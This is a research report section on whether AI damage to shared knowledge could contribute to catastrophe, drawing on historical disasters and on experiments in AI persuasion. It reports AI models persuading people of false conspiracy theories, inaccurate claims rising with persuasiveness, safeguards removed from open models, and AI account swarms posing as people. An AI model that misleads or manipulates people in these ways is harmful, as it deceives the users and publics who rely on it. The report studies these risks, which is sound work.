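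In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the Oxford philosopher Bales (2025) makes an argument he describes as complementary to Kasirzadeh's. A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. Bales breaks the idea into three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, these harms will do much more damage together than they would separately, and the total will be enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe. The harms include disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance, biological weapons, accidents and unemployment. He assumes that no single actor comes to dominate the world, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI agent pursues a goal without limit. These assumptions exclude some of the better-known AI takeover scenarios.

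In this model, two harms together can raise the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose an AI arms race raises *h* from 5% to 8%, while damaged knowledge raises *f* from 10% to 30%. The arms race alone would add 0.3 percentage points to the total risk and damaged knowledge alone would add 1 point, but together they would add 1.9 points.

But harms can also partly offset each other. People who distrust everything they see online may ignore a real warning about a virus, but they may also be harder to incite to violence. Bales aims only to show that a polycrisis is plausible enough to investigate, and like Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, he concentrates on what could go wrong. He also notes that disinformation campaigns had plausibly had little effect on election results by early 2025, so at least one of the harms may have been fairly weak then.

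### Whether the distinction matters

When damaged knowledge interacts with other dangers, it makes little sense to ask what share of the risk of catastrophe comes from damaged knowledge. In the arms race example, repairing the damage to knowledge would reduce the total risk from 2.4% to 0.8%, or by 1.6 percentage points. Ending the arms race instead would reduce it to 1.5%, or by 0.9 points. These reductions add up to 2.5 points, which is more than the entire risk, because some of the risk exists only when both problems are present, and fixing either one removes it. We can still ask how much a particular repair would help, and whether any risk would remain if the other dangers went away.

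The answers affect what a government should do. If *d* is close to zero, preventing pandemics and wars also prevents most of the catastrophes that damaged knowledge could lead to. The government could then concentrate on the beliefs that matter in an emergency, for example by ensuring that people have a source of health advice they trust before an outbreak starts. But preventing pandemics does not prevent lock-in. A government worried about lock-in would want to keep laboratories, archives and newsrooms that can check AI models without relying on them, even if this looked wasteful for decades. Some measures would help in both cases, since an independent laboratory is also useful in a pandemic.

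Damaged knowledge can be a serious problem even if it is only a risk factor. If a society faces four dangers, each with an *h* of 5%, and damaged knowledge raises *f* from 10% to 30% for all of them, the total risk rises by about 4 percentage points. A direct risk of about 4% would add the same amount.

Based on the arguments so far, the risk-factor view seems more likely to be right about most of the danger. It is clear how false beliefs could cause extra deaths in a pandemic, but nobody has yet explained convincingly how lock-in would become permanent. That is a reason to think *d* is small, but permanent lock-in would be so bad that even a small chance of it deserves attention.

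### What the survey of 272 experts can tell us

Real estimates would be more helpful than the illustrative numbers, and one possible source is the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues. Experts in that study put the chance of false information from AI causing catastrophic harm by 2030 at 12.8%, assuming business as usual. The study ran in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. For each risk in their field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and companies make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. With those efforts, the estimated chance of catastrophe from false information fell to 10% or less, but it stayed at 5% or above for all 24 risks, which include the loss of consensus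 reality and overreliance on AI.

The experts' worries did not always match their ratings of severity. Loss of consensus reality tied with dangerous AI capabilities for fourth among their top concerns. Overreliance ranked eighth as a concern but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may worry more about striking risks outside their own field, or may care about harms that the severity scale doesn't measure. The five-year limit might be another reason, because if people slowly lose the ability to check AI, the worst effects could easily come after 2030.

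The severity scale creates a bigger problem for estimating *d*. Large financial losses count as catastrophic, so a bad enough bank panic would qualify. So would a "global breakdown of truth and trust", for which the examples are civil wars and an inability to discern facts. An expert who expected such a breakdown could therefore call it catastrophic without expecting it to lead to anything else. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may have imagined different paths to the same level of harm. The results don't show how often they were thinking of damaged knowledge alone and how often of it combined with a war or a pandemic.

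There are also reasons to doubt the percentages, even on the study's own definition. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% or more. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the figures because the outcomes are probably correlated. But unless the correlation is very strong, the experts' estimates together imply that a catastrophe of some kind is more likely than not.

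Forecasting tournaments, which ask people to predict future events, have produced much lower estimates. Saeri and colleagues report a range of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. In one tournament, an event had to cause 800 million deaths to count, so much of the gap could come from the definition. The choice of participants may also matter, because specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Saeri and colleagues also say that their results are within a factor of ten of estimates on forecasting platforms, and cite a question about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or 200 billion dollars in losses. That question's death threshold is far below a million, so the agreement is little evidence about catastrophes on the larger scale.

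## Historical disasters in which failures of shared knowledge killed many people

Past disasters are probably better evidence than expert surveys for the argument's first premise, that failures of shared knowledge can cause or permit mass death. Four are especially useful because researchers have estimated either the number of deaths or the effect of a false belief. They are China's famine of 1959 to 1961, South Africa's delay in providing HIV drugs, the Rwandan genocide of 1994 and the first months of Covid-19 in the United States. AI caused none of them, but they can show how false beliefs have led to deaths and what else had to go wrong.

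### China's famine of 1959 to 1961

China's Great Famine killed more people than any other famine in history. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) gives a range of 16.5 to 45 million deaths, most of them in the countryside. The famine came during the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialise the country quickly and reorganise its farms into communes. The government had banned people from storing grain or trading food privately. Each autumn it took a quota of grain from every area to feed the cities, pay for imported machinery and build up reserves, and villagers lived on the rest. People died because of a false belief that the harvest was big enough to meet these quotas.

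China as a whole had enough food. Meng and colleagues calculate that after the government took its share of the 1959 harvest, the countryside had about 2,329 calories per person per day. They put the average needed to prevent mass starvation at 804, and that needed for heavy labour and healthy children at 1,871. So some areas must have had far less than others. Yet death rates were higher in the regions that grew more food per person.

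Their explanation is that the government fixed its quotas in advance from old figures. Officials often needed more than a year to measure a harvest, so a quota usually reflected production two or more years earlier. Meng and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary regions that each need 100 tons of grain. In a normal year the fertile region grows 250 tons and the poorer one 170. The government takes 106 tons from the first and 29 from the second, leaving each with more than 140. If both harvests then fall by a fifth and the quotas stay the same, the poorer region keeps 107 tons but the fertile one keeps only 94, and its people go hungry.

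They roughly estimate that these inflexible quotas account for 32% to 43% of the famine deaths, which is about 5 to 19 million people across the full range of death tolls. The estimate includes deaths from both late relief and excessive quotas, because the data can't be used to separate the two. It also doesn't isolate the harm from false beliefs, since a government with equally poor information could have taken less grain.

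Several things kept accurate information from influencing the quotas. Some local officials exaggerated their harvests to win promotion or because they felt pressure to meet targets. Others had under-reported in earlier years to keep grain for themselves or their villages, and the government had campaigned against this. An official who honestly reported a bad harvest in 1959 therefore looked much like one who was hiding grain. A political purge had also sent many statisticians away for re-education. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, raised the danger of famine at a party meeting in July 1959, Mao dismissed him, and the government ignored the warning when it set that autumn's quotas.

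False beliefs about farming probably also reduced the harvest. Officials told farmers to sow seeds very close together, and the crowded plants competed with one another and grew badly. Officials gave this instruction partly because the Soviet agronomist Trofim Lysenko had taught that plants of the same species do not compete. It is hard to say how much grain was lost this way, because the weather was also bad and the government had moved many farm workers into industry.

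The economist Amartya Sen has argued that famines do not happen in democracies with a reasonably free press. Newspapers report hunger early, and a government that faces elections has a strong reason to respond. Sen contrasted China with independent India, which was also very poor but avoided a famine on this scale. He thought censorship had misled China's rulers as well as its public. Peng's dismissal fits this account. But a free press provides both information and political pressure, and the Chinese case doesn't show which mattered more. Sen also pointed out that India's press did much less about everyday undernourishment, which kills slowly and rarely makes news.

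Historians disagree about how much Mao knew. The government later blamed local officials for deceiving it, an account that served the top leaders' interests. Meng and colleagues think party leaders may have been genuinely too optimistic. After July 1959, though, their ignorance was at least partly a choice. They began to respond systematically only in the summer of 1960, when a large proportion of the victims had already died, and ended the famine in 1961 by sending large amounts of grain to the countryside. The villagers knew they were starving but could do little about it, because the state had taken their grain and would not let them move elsewhere.

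### South Africa's delay in providing HIV drugs

In 1999 South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, announced that the HIV drug AZT was toxic and that the government would not provide it. He then questioned whether HIV causes AIDS, although nearly all scientists had long accepted that it does. His government restricted the use of nevirapine, a drug that reduces transmission from mother to child, even though South Africa could have had it free for five years. It also obstructed a US$72 million international grant to one province. His health minister promoted garlic, lemon juice and beetroot as remedies.

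*Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa* (Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues, 2008) estimates the harm by comparing the treatment people received with what the country could reasonably have provided. Chigwedere and colleagues assumed that a willing government could have treated 5% of the people who needed drugs in 2000, rising to 50% by 2005. For each year, they multiplied the number of AIDS deaths by the gap between this level and actual coverage. In 2005, for example, about 320,000 people died and coverage was 23%, a gap of 27 percentage points, which gives 86,400 lost lives. The total for 2000 to 2005 is 334,300. A "lost life" means an average of 6.7 years that treatment would have added. They also estimate that about 35,000 babies contracted HIV because the government did not give enough mothers nevirapine.

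The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the government could have reached 50% of patients. At 40%, it falls to 226,800 lost lives. At 70%, roughly what Namibia achieved, it rises to 503,300. Botswana reached 85%, so 50% looks cautious, although Botswana had far fewer patients to treat.

The economist Nicoli Nattrass made another estimate by comparing South Africa with one of its own provinces rather than with other countries. The Western Cape had defied the national policy and provided the drugs anyway. According to AIDSTruth's *New study confirms that AIDS denialism caused more than 330 000 deaths*, Nattrass calculated that the country could have prevented about 343,000 deaths between 1999 and 2007 by matching that province. The Western Cape was richer than most of the country, so other provinces might not have managed this. The two studies also cover different periods, so their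 close agreement is partly luck. But both methods suggest that the policy caused hundreds of thousands of deaths.

South Africa still had doctors, activists and independent judges who could challenge the president. The Treatment Action Campaign, a group that fought for access to HIV drugs, took the government to court, and in 2002 the Constitutional Court ordered it to make nevirapine available in public hospitals. A national programme to protect babies from HIV began in 2003, and drug treatment expanded over the next two years. But the health minister was still promoting her alternative remedies in 2008, the year Mbeki left office. Her successor publicly accepted that HIV causes AIDS.

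### Radio and the Rwandan genocide

In April 1994, after attackers shot down the plane carrying Rwanda's president, extremists from the Hutu majority seized the government and set out to exterminate the Tutsi minority. Between 500,000 and a million people died in about a hundred days. A popular radio station, RTLM, claimed that Tutsis were conspiring to gain power over the Hutus. It called them cockroaches and presented killing them as self-defence.

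Rwanda's hills made it possible to estimate the station's effect, because a hill between a village and a transmitter can block the signal. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used terrain maps to calculate how much of each village had reception. He compared villages in the same district, adjusting for their altitude and distance from the transmitter, so that the remaining differences in reception were close to random. He measured violence by the number of people local courts later prosecuted, about 509,000 in all.

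Yanagizawa-Drott found that full RTLM reception increased the number of perpetrators in a village by 62% to 69% compared with no reception. Because most villages had little reception, the station accounted for only about 51,000 perpetrators nationwide, or 10% of the total. It accounted for 29% of militia perpetrators. Most of the effect on militias came from reception in neighbouring villages, perhaps because militia members who had heard the station recruited people nearby. The state broadcaster, Radio Rwanda, whose propaganda was much less extreme, had no detectable effect. RTLM caused about 50,000 deaths if deaths were proportional to the number of perpetrators, an assumption Yanagizawa-Drott calls speculative.

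The political scientist Scott Straus had earlier reached a more sceptical conclusion. His *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* describes a survey of 210 people imprisoned for taking part in the genocide. About 85% of those who answered the question said that radio had not led them to join the attacks, and nobody named it as the main reason. Most said that local leaders or groups of violent men had recruited them face to face. Most of the killing also took place before mid-May, while the most extreme surviving broadcasts date from later. Straus concluded that radio had only marginal effects, such as encouraging some hard-line leaders. He repeated this view in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019), which came out after Yanagizawa-Drott's study.

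These findings conflict less than they seem to. If radio influenced a few militia leaders who then recruited their neighbours, most perpetrators could truthfully say that a person had recruited them. An effect of 10% is also arguably marginal. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and violence in the Rwandan genocide II* adds that the comparison between villages cannot disprove Straus's main argument that broadcasts matter only within a wider context of violence.

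Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, argues that radio reception in a village may be a poor guide to what its residents heard, because people in this part of Africa often carried radios to work in the fields or listened together. Danning fitted Yanagizawa-Drott's model to three quarters of the villages and tested it on the rest. Given two villages, the model correctly picked the more violent one 64.4% of the time with the reception data and 64.5% without. This makes the 10% estimate less certain, but doesn't show that the true effect was smaller. If people in villages with poor reception also heard the broadcasts, comparing villages might understate the station's effect.

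It is also unclear how much of the effect came from false beliefs. RTLM let listeners know that the government would not punish them for killing Tutsis or taking their property, which was true. Hutus also had reason to fear refusing to join in, because soldiers and militias killed thousands of Hutus who opposed the genocide. Some listeners may have taken part out of greed or fear without believing the propaganda.

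Nobody stopped the broadcasts in time. The commander of the United Nations force in Rwanda asked other countries to jam the station. The United States estimated that this would cost about $4 million and decided against it. The genocide ended in July, when a Tutsi-led rebel army defeated the government.

### Two television programmes and Covid-19

The early Covid-19 pandemic in the United States is a different kind of case, because people could choose what to believe. *Misinformation During a Pandemic* (Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues, 2020) studied the audiences of the country's two most popular cable news programmes, both on Fox News. Tucker Carlson warned his viewers about the virus from early February 2020. Sean Hannity dismissed the danger at first and gradually changed his position from late February. Since both were on the same conservative channel, their viewers were probably more alike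 than Fox viewers and non-viewers.

Areas with more exposure to Hannity's programme had more cases and deaths. Bursztyn and colleagues found the same result using an instrumental variable, a factor that affects which programme people watch but should not otherwise affect how many of them fall ill. They used this method because people who already took fewer precautions might have preferred Hannity, which could also explain the pattern. Infected viewers can also pass the virus to people who watch neither programme, so a false belief can kill people who don't hold it.

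The study compares two programmes that differed for a few weeks in one country, so it can't be used to estimate how many of the pandemic's millions of deaths came from misinformation. But it is good evidence that a false belief among ordinary people can increase deaths without any coercion, even when a warning is available on the same channel. Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues (2022) later found in *Opinions as Facts* that people across the political spectrum chose opinion programmes over straight news even when the researchers offered large rewards for learning facts. Making accurate news available may therefore not be enough.

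### What the four cases have in common

| Case | Total deaths | Part linked to the failure of knowledge | Who held or spread the false belief | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1959–61 | 16.5 to 45 million | 32% to 43% of deaths, through inflexible quotas | National leaders and local officials | Relief from summer 1960 and large grain deliveries in 1961 |
| South Africa, 2000–05 | About 1.76 million AIDS deaths | 226,800 to 503,300 lost lives | The president and health minister | A court ruling in 2002, treatment from 2003 and new leaders in 2008 |
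| Rwanda, 1994 | 500,000 to 1 million | About 10% of perpetrators, though critics dispute this | Extremist leaders and some of the public | Military defeat after about 100 days |
| Covid-19 in the US, early 2020 | No separate total for the weeks studied | More cases and deaths where people watched Hannity | A television host and some of his viewers | The host changed his position over several weeks |

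Three of the four disasters required state power. China's government took food by force, and Rwanda's sent soldiers and militias to kill people. South Africa's government used no violence, but it controlled the public hospitals on which most patients relied. These three disasters also killed the most people. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that an AI adviser that tells a ruler what he wants to hear could be at least as dangerous as AI that misleads the general public.

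In every case, many people knew the truth while others were dying. Chinese villagers knew that they had no food, and South African doctors knew that the drugs worked. But the people whose decisions mattered had not heard this, did not believe it, or were free to ignore it. None of the cases resembles the dependent society described earlier, in which an AI provides nearly all the answers and nobody can check them, so they are better evidence about failures to use knowledge than about its complete loss.

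Some delays in correcting a mistake killed people much faster than others. China's leaders changed course about a year after Peng's warning, while South Africa took roughly four years to start a national treatment programme. But even on the lowest estimate, the Chinese famine killed an average of about 15,000 people a day over its three years. The South African delay killed about 150 people a day, so a one-month delay was about a hundred times deadlier in China.

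### The disasters that did not happen

These four cases can't show how often serious misinformation leads to disaster. They are on the list because many people died and somebody studied why, and the list leaves out societies that held equally bad beliefs and suffered no disaster. If history contained only ten badly misinformed governments and four of them caused a disaster, misinformation would be extremely dangerous, with a 40% chance of disaster for each government, but if there were 1,000 such governments, the chance would be 0.4%.

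To find out how likely seriously false beliefs are to lead a government into disaster, researchers would have to list governments that held such beliefs before learning what happened to them, then compare them with well-informed governments in similar circumstances. That would be difficult, partly because harmless mistakes leave few traces in the records.

Comparisons within the cases help a little. After the famine, China kept much the same quota system but took less grain. The government's share of the harvest fell from almost 30% in 1960 to about 10% in 1965 and stayed below 20% for the next two decades. Production per person later fell by 5% to 10% several times, but no famine followed. As far as Meng and colleagues can tell, the system was no better at adjusting to a bad harvest, but villages now had enough left over to survive a mistake. Similarly, the Western Cape government could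 not change a false belief but prevented some of the harm from it. Straus mentions one government-controlled district in Rwanda, Giti, where no genocidal violence took place.

Selection can also make false beliefs look less dangerous than they are. Deaths are easiest to estimate when a policy has a clear start and researchers have a comparison, such as a neighbouring country or a village behind a hill. Researchers might never estimate the harm from a false belief that slightly shortened many lives everywhere over several generations. No historical record can include human extinction, so the absence of an existential catastrophe from these cases is only weak evidence that damaged knowledge could not cause one.

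### Direct causes and risk factors in the historical record

The South African and Covid-19 cases fit the risk-factor view well. In both, a virus killed people and false beliefs weakened the response. The South African toll is below this report's threshold of a million deaths, but the same failure in a larger country or over a longer period could have exceeded it. Rwanda fits less neatly, because the danger that false beliefs added to was a government that had already decided to kill. Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that about 90% of the perpetrators would have taken part without the radio station RTLM. The station made an organised genocide worse, but the evidence does not suggest that it could have caused one in a peaceful country.

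China's famine comes closest to having damaged knowledge as a direct cause. No epidemic or war explains the deaths, and although grain production per person fell by about 15% in 1959, the country still had enough food to keep everyone alive. Even the lowest combination of estimates links about 5 million deaths to quotas that did not respond to the real harvest. The bad harvest looks more like a trigger than the underlying cause. But the underlying cause also included a state that took people's food and prevented them from looking for more, and without it false figures would have killed far fewer people.

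So the first premise seems to be true for catastrophes, though a failure of shared knowledge has usually needed a separate danger or a government with great power over people's lives to cause one. The cases don't support the idea of permanent lock-in. Each false belief stopped shaping policy or behaviour within a decade because of an outside check, such as a judge, a rebel army or the growing number of dead. To cause a worse failure, AI would probably have to weaken those checks as well as spread false beliefs.

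## Mass persuasion by AI

RTLM broadcast the same propaganda to every listener within range. A chatbot can talk with each person separately and answer their doubts, so AI might be much more persuasive than a radio station.

*Persuasion* means changing what people believe or do by communicating with them. *Manipulation* is persuasion that misleads people or bypasses their judgement, for example by inventing evidence or hiding who is speaking. A doctor can persuade patients to take a vaccine by explaining its trial results, but making up a trial would be manipulation. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed and Brown (2024) complain that current definitions of AI persuasion are unclear. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), for instance, treats any significant shift in opinion as a sign of successful "persuasion and manipulation".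 That measure would count a chatbot as manipulative for talking someone out of drinking bleach, even if it only gave them accurate information.

For AI persuasion to contribute to a catastrophe, it has to change minds in conversation, do so for long enough to alter what people do, and reach a very large number of people. Researchers have strong evidence that AI can change minds, mixed evidence that the changes last and affect behaviour, and very little evidence about how many people it could reach.

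### Changing minds in a conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, which included 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with one of 19 AI models told to argue for a particular side, and then rated their agreement again. On average, the conversations moved opinions by 9.4 percentage points compared with a control group. Reading a 200-word AI-written message instead moved opinions by about 7 points.

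Tailoring arguments to each person, which many people fear AI will do, added less than half a point to the persuasive effect on average. Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, with a predicted gain of 1.6 points for ten times as much computing power in training. Models told to use facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of several replies would be most persuasive. Using it to choose replies raised a small, freely available model's effect from about 6 points to about 9. That made the small model roughly as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time, so propagandists may not need access to the best AI.

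The more persuasive conversations also tended to be less accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to persuade people with information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinions by 15.9 points and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of the persuasive methods, since telling one model to make up information did not make it more persuasive. Perhaps a model runs out of true facts when it has to produce many.

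In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues describe experiments they ran during the campaigns for the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned people to talk to an AI model that supported one of the two leading candidates. The conversations changed people's preferences by more than traditional video advertisements usually do, and roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later. But participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the results might not carry over to real political settings.

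AI also persuades better than skilled people, at least in writing. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared AI with paid members of the public. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared it with more skilled persuaders, in experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Ordinary members of the public moved opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite debaters by 8.3. AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000.

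The advantage seems to come from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI models produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the models write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than debaters who had practised against AI. This fits the small effect of tailoring, and suggests that today's models persuade by supplying a lot of information rather than by understanding each person unusually well.

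### Whether the change lasts and affects behaviour

Most of the persuasive effect fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with people who had talked to AI or human persuaders five to ten months earlier. Among those who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. These effects came from one or a few conversations, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of hundreds of conversations over several years would accumulate.

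How long a persuasive effect has to last to do harm depends on the danger. Someone deciding whether to evacuate or take a vaccine may need to be misled for only a few days. Lock-in would require a false belief to last for generations, and we can't learn much about that from experiments that end after ten months.

Opinions also matter less than actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults to talk to an AI model, which tried to persuade those in the treatment groups to sign a real petition. To sign, people had to visit another website and give their name and email address. The conversations increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions the most did not gain the most signatures. The conversations changed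 opinions mainly among people who did not already support the cause, but increased signing mainly among those who did.

AI could therefore be dangerous even if it converts few people, because it might get others to act on beliefs they already hold. Straus thought that radio in Rwanda mainly had this kind of effect, encouraging some leaders who were already hard-line. But signing a petition takes a minute and puts nobody at risk. In a separate test, AI raised almost 15 pence more for Save the Children than professional canvassers did, out of each £1 that participants could give or keep. Neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating about four and a half months later.

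### Whether truth has an advantage

If true claims were naturally more persuasive than false ones, making persuasion easier would help a society correct its errors. Some early evidence was encouraging. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that conversations with an AI model substantially reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Stafford argues in *Language models are persuasive* that AI's persuasiveness is good news because it relies mainly on civility and evidence.

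AI can reduce belief in conspiracy theories even when little evidence is available. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments run within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The first included 472 people who suspected a conspiracy, and the second 1,042. Talking to an AI model reduced belief in the person's own theory by about 7 points compared with an unrelated conversation, and by about 6 compared with reading a list of facts. After the attempt on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the model relied less on facts and more on urging people to wait for them. The evidence of longer effects is mixed. Two months later, people who had talked to the model about that attempt were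 less likely to think that the truth about a second attempt on Trump would stay hidden. But the conversations about Kirk did not significantly reduce suspicions about a later attack on a church in Michigan.

These experiments used AI only to argue against conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and randomly assigned each person to an AI model that argued for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

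| AI model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, false theories were about as easy to promote as to refute, unless the model was instructed to be accurate. Even that instruction did not completely solve the problem, because a model can mislead people by choosing true facts that suggest a false conclusion. Participants also had trouble recognising falsehoods. In the contests with human experts, the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt the other side had lied.

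Truth did have some advantages. Very large changes in belief were more common when the AI argued against a theory. With the unprotected version of GPT-4o, 16% of people moved at least 40 points away from a theory, while 7% moved that far towards one. People were also more careful about what they would say in public. After an AI argued against a theory, the share who said they would post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for a theory, that share rose by about 9 points, which could have been due to chance. The researchers used mock posts to measure this, so real behaviour may differ.

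Corrections also worked: belief fell to about 6 points below where it had started when a second conversation rebutted the unprotected model's false claims. But people received this correction immediately and learned from it that the AI had misled them. In ordinary life, many people would never receive a correction, because falsehoods are quicker to produce than to check.

Developers can also give truth an advantage. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in most conversations, and belief in it fell by 14 points. But a propagandist can choose a model without such safeguards or remove them from a freely available one.

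### Fake accounts and fake agreement

A propagandist could also change people's minds through AI-controlled accounts that pose as ordinary people, without getting anyone to talk to a chatbot for ten minutes. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn about groups of such accounts, or *swarms*, in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*. Each account in a swarm has its own lasting identity and memory. The accounts work towards a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to the responses they get, and need little human supervision. Older networks of fake accounts were easier to detect because they tended to repeat the same messages at the same times.

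A swarm could make a fringe opinion look popular. A reader has some reason to worry if 100 strangers each report that a vaccine made them ill, but has only one person's word for it if one person controls all 100 accounts. A swarm could also harass journalists or scientists until they stopped speaking publicly.

These are mostly predictions. Schroeder and colleagues describe the harms to democracy as conditional and note that some trends, such as greater reliance on verified news outlets, could reduce them. Fake images and recordings appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. Political campaigns and covert influence operations now reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with voters, according to Hackenburg and colleagues. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network has copied articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so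 that AI developers will collect them as training data. These examples don't show how many people changed their minds.

The best-studied older campaign suggests that reaching many people is a serious obstacle. In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency used fake Twitter accounts to influence Americans. 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues point out that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, and that its human staff could not write or adapt as quickly as AI. But producing more content does not guarantee more readers, especially if every other campaign can do the same.

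### The argument from super-persuasive AI

Future systems might be much more persuasive than the ones in these experiments. In *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* (2026), the philosopher Ari Deller argues that such systems could damage knowledge even among people who reason carefully. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Within our lifetimes, AI will become far more persuasive than humans.
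2. Technical problems in training make it plausible that this AI will not be reliably truthful.
3. If such AI is widely available, people will often meet highly persuasive arguments for false conclusions.
4. The fact that an argument seems convincing will then be poor evidence that its conclusion is true.
5. People will therefore have less justification for beliefs they form by listening to arguments.

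Philosophers call the problem in the last two steps *undercutting defeat*. An undercutting defeater gives you a reason to distrust your evidence without showing that your belief is false. If you learn that a red lamp is shining on a wall, the wall's red appearance is no longer good evidence of its colour, though the wall may still be red.

To illustrate the fourth step, suppose half the claims you meet are true, and you can find a convincing argument for 80% of the true ones but only 20% of the false ones. A claim with a convincing argument is then 80% likely to be true. If AI can produce a convincing argument for 95% of the true claims and 95% of the false ones, the figure drops to 50%, the same as before you saw the argument.

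Current evidence only partly supports the first premise. AI already beats elite debaters, but mostly because it writes faster, and there may be psychological limits to how far anyone can be persuaded. The second premise fits most of the models that Costello and colleagues tested, but GPT-5.2 shows that developers can make a capable model much harder to use for deception. The fourth step seems plausible for someone reading arguments from strangers, because people judged the accuracy of claims badly.

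This argument is weaker where people can check what they are told or have other reasons to trust the source. Mathematicians accepted the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis because several independent programs had checked it, not because it sounded convincing. Patients also have evidence about their doctor's training and past advice. So the argument gives a good reason to expect damage in politics, ethics and other subjects where checking is hard, but it doesn't show that people would lose all justification for what they believe. Deller also expects super-persuasive AI to worsen motivated reasoning, in which people look for arguments for what they already want to believe.

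### From a conversation to a catastrophe

To see how an experimental effect might lead to mass death, imagine a worldwide pandemic in which refusing a vaccine raises a person's risk of dying by one percentage point. AI models try to persuade people to refuse. The number of extra deaths is roughly

population × share of people reached × increase in refusal × extra risk of death

Suppose each conversation increases vaccine refusal by 12.9 percentage points, the immediate effect on opinions in the follow-up study. This is a guess, because moving an opinion by 12.9 points on a scale is not the same as changing 12.9% of decisions. The effect on petitions was similar, but refusing a vaccine is a much bigger step than signing a petition.

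If 1% of the world's 8 billion people had such a conversation just before deciding, about 10 million more people would refuse the vaccine and about 100,000 more would die. If 10% did, the extra deaths would reach about a million, this report's threshold for a catastrophe. If that 10% decided months later, when the effect had fallen to 1.9 points, there would be about 150,000 extra deaths. The calculation leaves out people who catch the virus from someone who refused, so the real toll could be higher.

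It also assumes that 800 million people would listen. The political conversations with AI and human experts typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers paid participants about £12 an hour. At that rate, paying 800 million people would cost more than £2 billion, and the payments would be hard to keep secret. Without payment, most people would probably ignore a stranger who wanted to discuss vaccines for 15 minutes.

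Competing persuaders would reduce the effect further. If health agencies used AI to reach a different 8% of people, and each conversation lowered refusal by as much as the other side's conversations raised it, the million extra deaths would fall to about 200,000. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on AI persuasion and deception, raises the possibility that opposing persuaders could cancel each other out. But the two sides may not reach the same people or act equally quickly. For example, an agency that waits for trial results may reach people after they have decided.

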